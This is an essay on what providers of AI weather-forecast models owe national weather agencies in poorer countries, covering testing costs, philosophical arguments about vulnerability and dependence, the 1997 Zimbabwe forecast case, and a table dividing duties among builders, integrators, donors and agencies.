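Hindcasts for 20 rainy seasons of 150 days would require 3,000 forecasts. One graphics chip would need 125 hours to run them at the AIFS's speed of two and a half minutes each. The South African WhatsApp service rents a powerful chip for $1.49 an hour, according to *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap*. At that price, the computing would cost less than $200, or about $9,300 for an ensemble of 50.

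Staff would cost more than the ensemble. Malawi's pilot budgeted at most $86 an hour for MET Norway's staff, and at that rate a month of one analyst's time would cost about $14,000. The analyst and the ensemble together would cost less than a tenth of the pilot's $250,000 budget. This estimate leaves out storage and the agency's own time, but it supports the claim that a provider can run a basic check at modest cost.

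The cost of testing a model in every country could still discourage a centre from releasing it free, and agencies would then lose more than they gained. However, hindcasts from a global model cover every country, so the builder needs to run them only once. Most of the remaining cost is scoring them country by country, which would come to about $1.4 million for 100 countries at the same rate. Regional centres and donors could share that work. A builder that publishes a model for anyone to download could then meet its duty by providing the hindcasts and listing what it has tested.

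Some errors are impossible for any provider to detect. For example, two floods in a valley are too few to confirm that a 10% flood probability there is right. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the philosopher Robert Goodin's work, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to help falls mainly on people who know how to resuscitate someone, and others have an excuse. By the same reasoning, a provider has no duty to measure an error that nobody can measure. But it can tell the agency that the error is unknown, which takes almost no effort.

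### Dependence as a source of duty

Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities to their children, friends and clients because those people are especially vulnerable to their choices, whether or not anyone made a promise. By the same reasoning, people can have duties to strangers, including strangers abroad. Goodin would therefore disagree with a provider that claimed to owe an agency only what it promised.

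Goodin argues that a duty falls on a particular person because of that person's "special ability to help". On this view, the duty to check a forecast would fall on its provider rather than on just any rich organisation. The provider would also owe less to Germany's weather service, which has the staff and instruments to protect itself.

In *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*, Panitch and Horne object that vulnerability is only a "middle-man", because people are vulnerable to some harm and the harm is what creates the duty. The argument about forecasts is compatible with this objection. The deaths a flood would cause are the reason to act, and the agency's dependence helps identify who is best placed to do so. Panitch and Horne direct their objection at theories of the welfare state, and they accept that vulnerability can explain duties to care for people who depend on us.

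A more useful objection is that what a provider owes an agency depends partly on how the agency came to rely on it. Goodin considers this history irrelevant, so a bystander who can help has the same duty as the person who caused the danger. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, disagree, drawing on the philosopher Eva Kittay. On their view, a provider that persuaded an agency to switch off its old model would owe it more than a provider whose free model the agency had downloaded on its own initiative. This view is more plausible than Goodin's, and its duties are less likely to discourage providers from releasing models for free.

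Providers can also point out that the agency chose the forecast, issues the warning, knows the country and answers to its public. Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that a state's special responsibility for its citizens is a way of dividing up duties that everyone has. If the state responsible for some people can't or won't protect them, as with refugees, others still have a duty to help. By the same reasoning, the agency has the main responsibility for warnings, but the provider still has to help with the parts the agency can't do.

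Hardwig's work suggests another reply. He argues that a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the agency issues a warning because it trusts the provider, and the provider leaves all local checking to the agency, neither has any evidence about the area the warning covers.

### Protection the agency did not ask for

A provider could take its duties too far, for example by refusing to supply a model until the agency has enough gauges, or by switching off a system it considers unsafe. Either action would let a foreign organisation decide what a national agency may use.

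Withholding AI models from countries with few weather instruments to protect them could prevent anyone from learning how the models perform there. Rogers and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical research, where researchers excluded pregnant women, children and other groups from trials to protect them, which left doctors with too little evidence about how to treat those groups. Rogers and colleagues also warn that protective measures can create new vulnerabilities, and argue that the best responses involve the people being protected and strengthen their ability to act for themselves.

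Most of the proposed duties would give an agency more information and more choice. A provider can offer a local test, and the agency can decline it and use the model anyway. Disclosure should be less optional, because the people the warnings are meant to protect bear most of the risk and have not agreed to it. If a provider knows that its model badly underestimates heavy rain, it should tell the agency, even if the agency would rather not know.

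### An unchecked forecast compared with none

People can die if forecasts are withheld until they have been tested. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* reports that 60% of Africans lack effective early warning, and that disaster death rates are six times lower in countries with effective systems. Warnings probably explain only part of that difference, since countries with good warnings also tend to have stronger houses and better roads. Even so, a mediocre forecast can save many lives where there is no other warning.

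Suppose a river town has one dangerous flood a year, which kills ten people without a warning and two with one. An untested AI forecast would give warning of four floods in ten, while volunteers watching the river upstream would give warning of six.

| Source of warnings | Floods with a warning, out of 10 | Lives saved in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| AI forecast | 4 | 32 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 48 |
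| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 7.6 on average | 61 |

In a town without volunteers, holding the forecast back for a year of testing would lead to 3.2 more deaths on average. If the test led to an improvement that caught one more flood in ten, that would save 0.8 more lives a year, so it would take four years to make up for the delay. It would be better to use the forecast while testing it, and label it as untested.

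In a town with volunteers, adding the forecast saves about 13 more lives over ten years. But if the agency stops supporting the volunteers because it now has AI, 16 more people die than before. The World Bank recommends deploying new systems quickly but retiring old ones cautiously, which would avoid this loss. Almost every agency already has some other forecast. Malawi, for example, had a physics-based model before its AI pilot, so "better than nothing" would have been too low a standard there.

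An unchecked forecast can also do harm by making people feel safe. In the town without volunteers, the AI misses six floods, and some people might stay at home during them because they have heard that no flood is coming. An average of more than five extra people would have to die in each of those floods from this false confidence to cancel out the 32 lives saved. That is unlikely if people had no way to see floods coming before the forecasts, but possible if they used to watch the river and stopped.

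*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) examined forecasts and deaths in the United States over 12 years. It found that more people died when forecasts were too mild, but deaths did not fall when forecasts were too extreme, so the two kinds of error did not cancel out. An AI model that underestimates record weather therefore makes the more dangerous kind of error. The size of the effect could differ in poorer countries, where people have fewer ways to protect themselves.

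A forecast can also do harm by prompting costly action. In 1997, as a strong El Niño developed, a forum of southern African forecasters gave Zimbabwe a 50% chance of below-normal rain for the following January to March, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 15% chance of above-normal rain. According to an account published by Tudor Rose, the media warned of the "mother of all El Niños" and catastrophic crop failures. Many farmers planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and others because they couldn't get credit. Near-normal rain fell, and many people blamed the weather service for misleading them.

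Forecasts of this type usually divide past years into three equal groups, so near-normal rain has a chance of about 33% before anyone makes a forecast. The forum's forecast put it at 35%, barely higher. The outcome therefore did not show that the forecast was wrong. Tudor Rose reports that many farmers had understood it to mean no rain would come. A report on Zimbabwe dated 11 February 1998 from FAO, the UN's food agency, attributes the reduced planting to the late rains as well as to repeated drought warnings, so the forecast was not the only cause.

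An unchecked forecast is therefore worse than none when its harm outweighs the benefit of its correct warnings. It can do harm by displacing a better source, prompting needless and costly action, or giving false confidence. The Zimbabwean case also shows that even a carefully tested forecast can do harm if banks treat a 50% chance of drought as a certainty.

### Open access, joint development, national control and observations

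Supporters of open access argue that free models let poorer countries produce forecasts that once required a supercomputer. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* says NVIDIA democratised forecasting by releasing its models, and estimates that seven southern African countries could share a system for about $22,000 a year. A failed trial at that price would waste little money. The case for access is strongest in countries like South Africa, which have the staff and observations needed to test a model.

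Mozaffari and colleagues object that cheaper forecasts are democratic only in a limited sense. The forecasts may help people make decisions, but a few rich countries and companies still choose what to build and how to judge it. Other countries become consumers of systems they can't audit or adapt. Wide access to one model also carries a risk, because if every agency in a region uses it, they may all miss the same storm. *Three Ceilings* cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that decisions can get worse overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm.

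Mozaffari and colleagues favour *joint development*, in which forecasters and local communities help decide what a system is for and contribute their own knowledge. In workshops in Zimbabwe, for example, farmers first discussed how the last season's forecast had turned out and presented their own signs of the coming season's weather, according to Tudor Rose. Researchers then explained the new forecast and used local rainfall records to convert its probabilities into amounts of rain. Explaining the forecast this way could have prevented the belief that no rain would come.

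Joint development takes a lot of staff time. A provider with 40 recipient agencies could not easily give each one as many hours as MET Norway budgeted for Malawi. Partners who have built a system together may also be reluctant to publish its failures, so an outsider should still score the system.

Supporters of *national control* want countries to be able to train and run models on their own computers, so they can set their own priorities and don't lose their forecasts if a foreign provider changes its terms. Mozaffari and colleagues report that only 32 countries have the large data centres that AI cloud services need. But owning computers would not make an agency independent, because it would probably still train its model on ERA5 and start each forecast from a foreign analysis. An agency can get much of the benefit more cheaply by keeping a copy of the model, deciding when to install updates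 and storing its own archive of forecasts and observations.

Others would pay for observations first, because better measurements help with both forecasting and checking. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that spending on observations would improve accuracy more than further spending on computing, even though observation networks take longer to build. The World Bank worries that new AI companies could weaken the public agencies that make the measurements and divert their budgets. It wants companies that use the data to contribute money or in-kind support.

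This is a good reason to put observations ahead of a second AI model, but it doesn't justify withholding a first one. New stations will take time to produce a useful record. In the meantime, forecasters can use the model with caution and start saving its output.

### Dividing the duties

A *model builder* trains and releases the model, an *integrator* adapts and installs it, and a *donor* pays. Their duties differ because each knows and controls different things.

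| Duty | Model builder | Integrator | Donor | Agency | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Supply hindcasts | Score them against local records | Pay for the test | Provide readings and choose what to test | Vulnerability: the provider is best able to help |
| Disclosure of untested conditions | List the regions and weather tested | Add what is unknown in this country | Publish the results | Tell those who act on the warnings | Epistemic dependence: trust needs evidence behind it |
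| Notice of changes | Announce new versions and inputs | Rerun past cases | Require notice in the contract | Record when each version began | Epistemic dependence: old evidence may not apply |
| Monitoring | Investigate faults that users report | Compare errors across countries | Pay for it after installation | Save forecasts and observations | Credence goods: delivery does not reveal quality |
| Withdrawal | Warn users of serious faults | Restore the old system on request | Pay for the transition | Decide whether to stop | Vulnerability: abrupt withdrawal can harm those who depend on a system |
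| Funding of observations | Contribute if it profits from the data | Share readings from its instruments | Pay most of the cost | Choose sites and maintain them | Fairness and ability to pay |

Donors are more likely to overlook planning for withdrawal than any of their other duties, because grants end. An agency that has retired its old model can then be left with less than it had before the grant. A donor should set aside money for the transition before the new system becomes the main one. The agency should make the final decision on whether to withdraw a faulty forecast, since it can best judge whether that forecast is still better than the alternatives in the middle of a rainy season.

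The main argument covers only help that is cheap to give, so it does not require every provider to fund observations. Malawi's observation programme, at $3.8 million, is too expensive to fall under it, and governments and development funds should bear most of that cost. A company that earns money from public weather data has a separate duty, based on fairness, to contribute, and it should contribute more as it earns more.

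One organisation can have several roles. In Djibouti, Chinese state bodies built, installed and donated the system, so no independent donor could insist on published results. The regional climate centre could score the system's warnings and publish the results instead.
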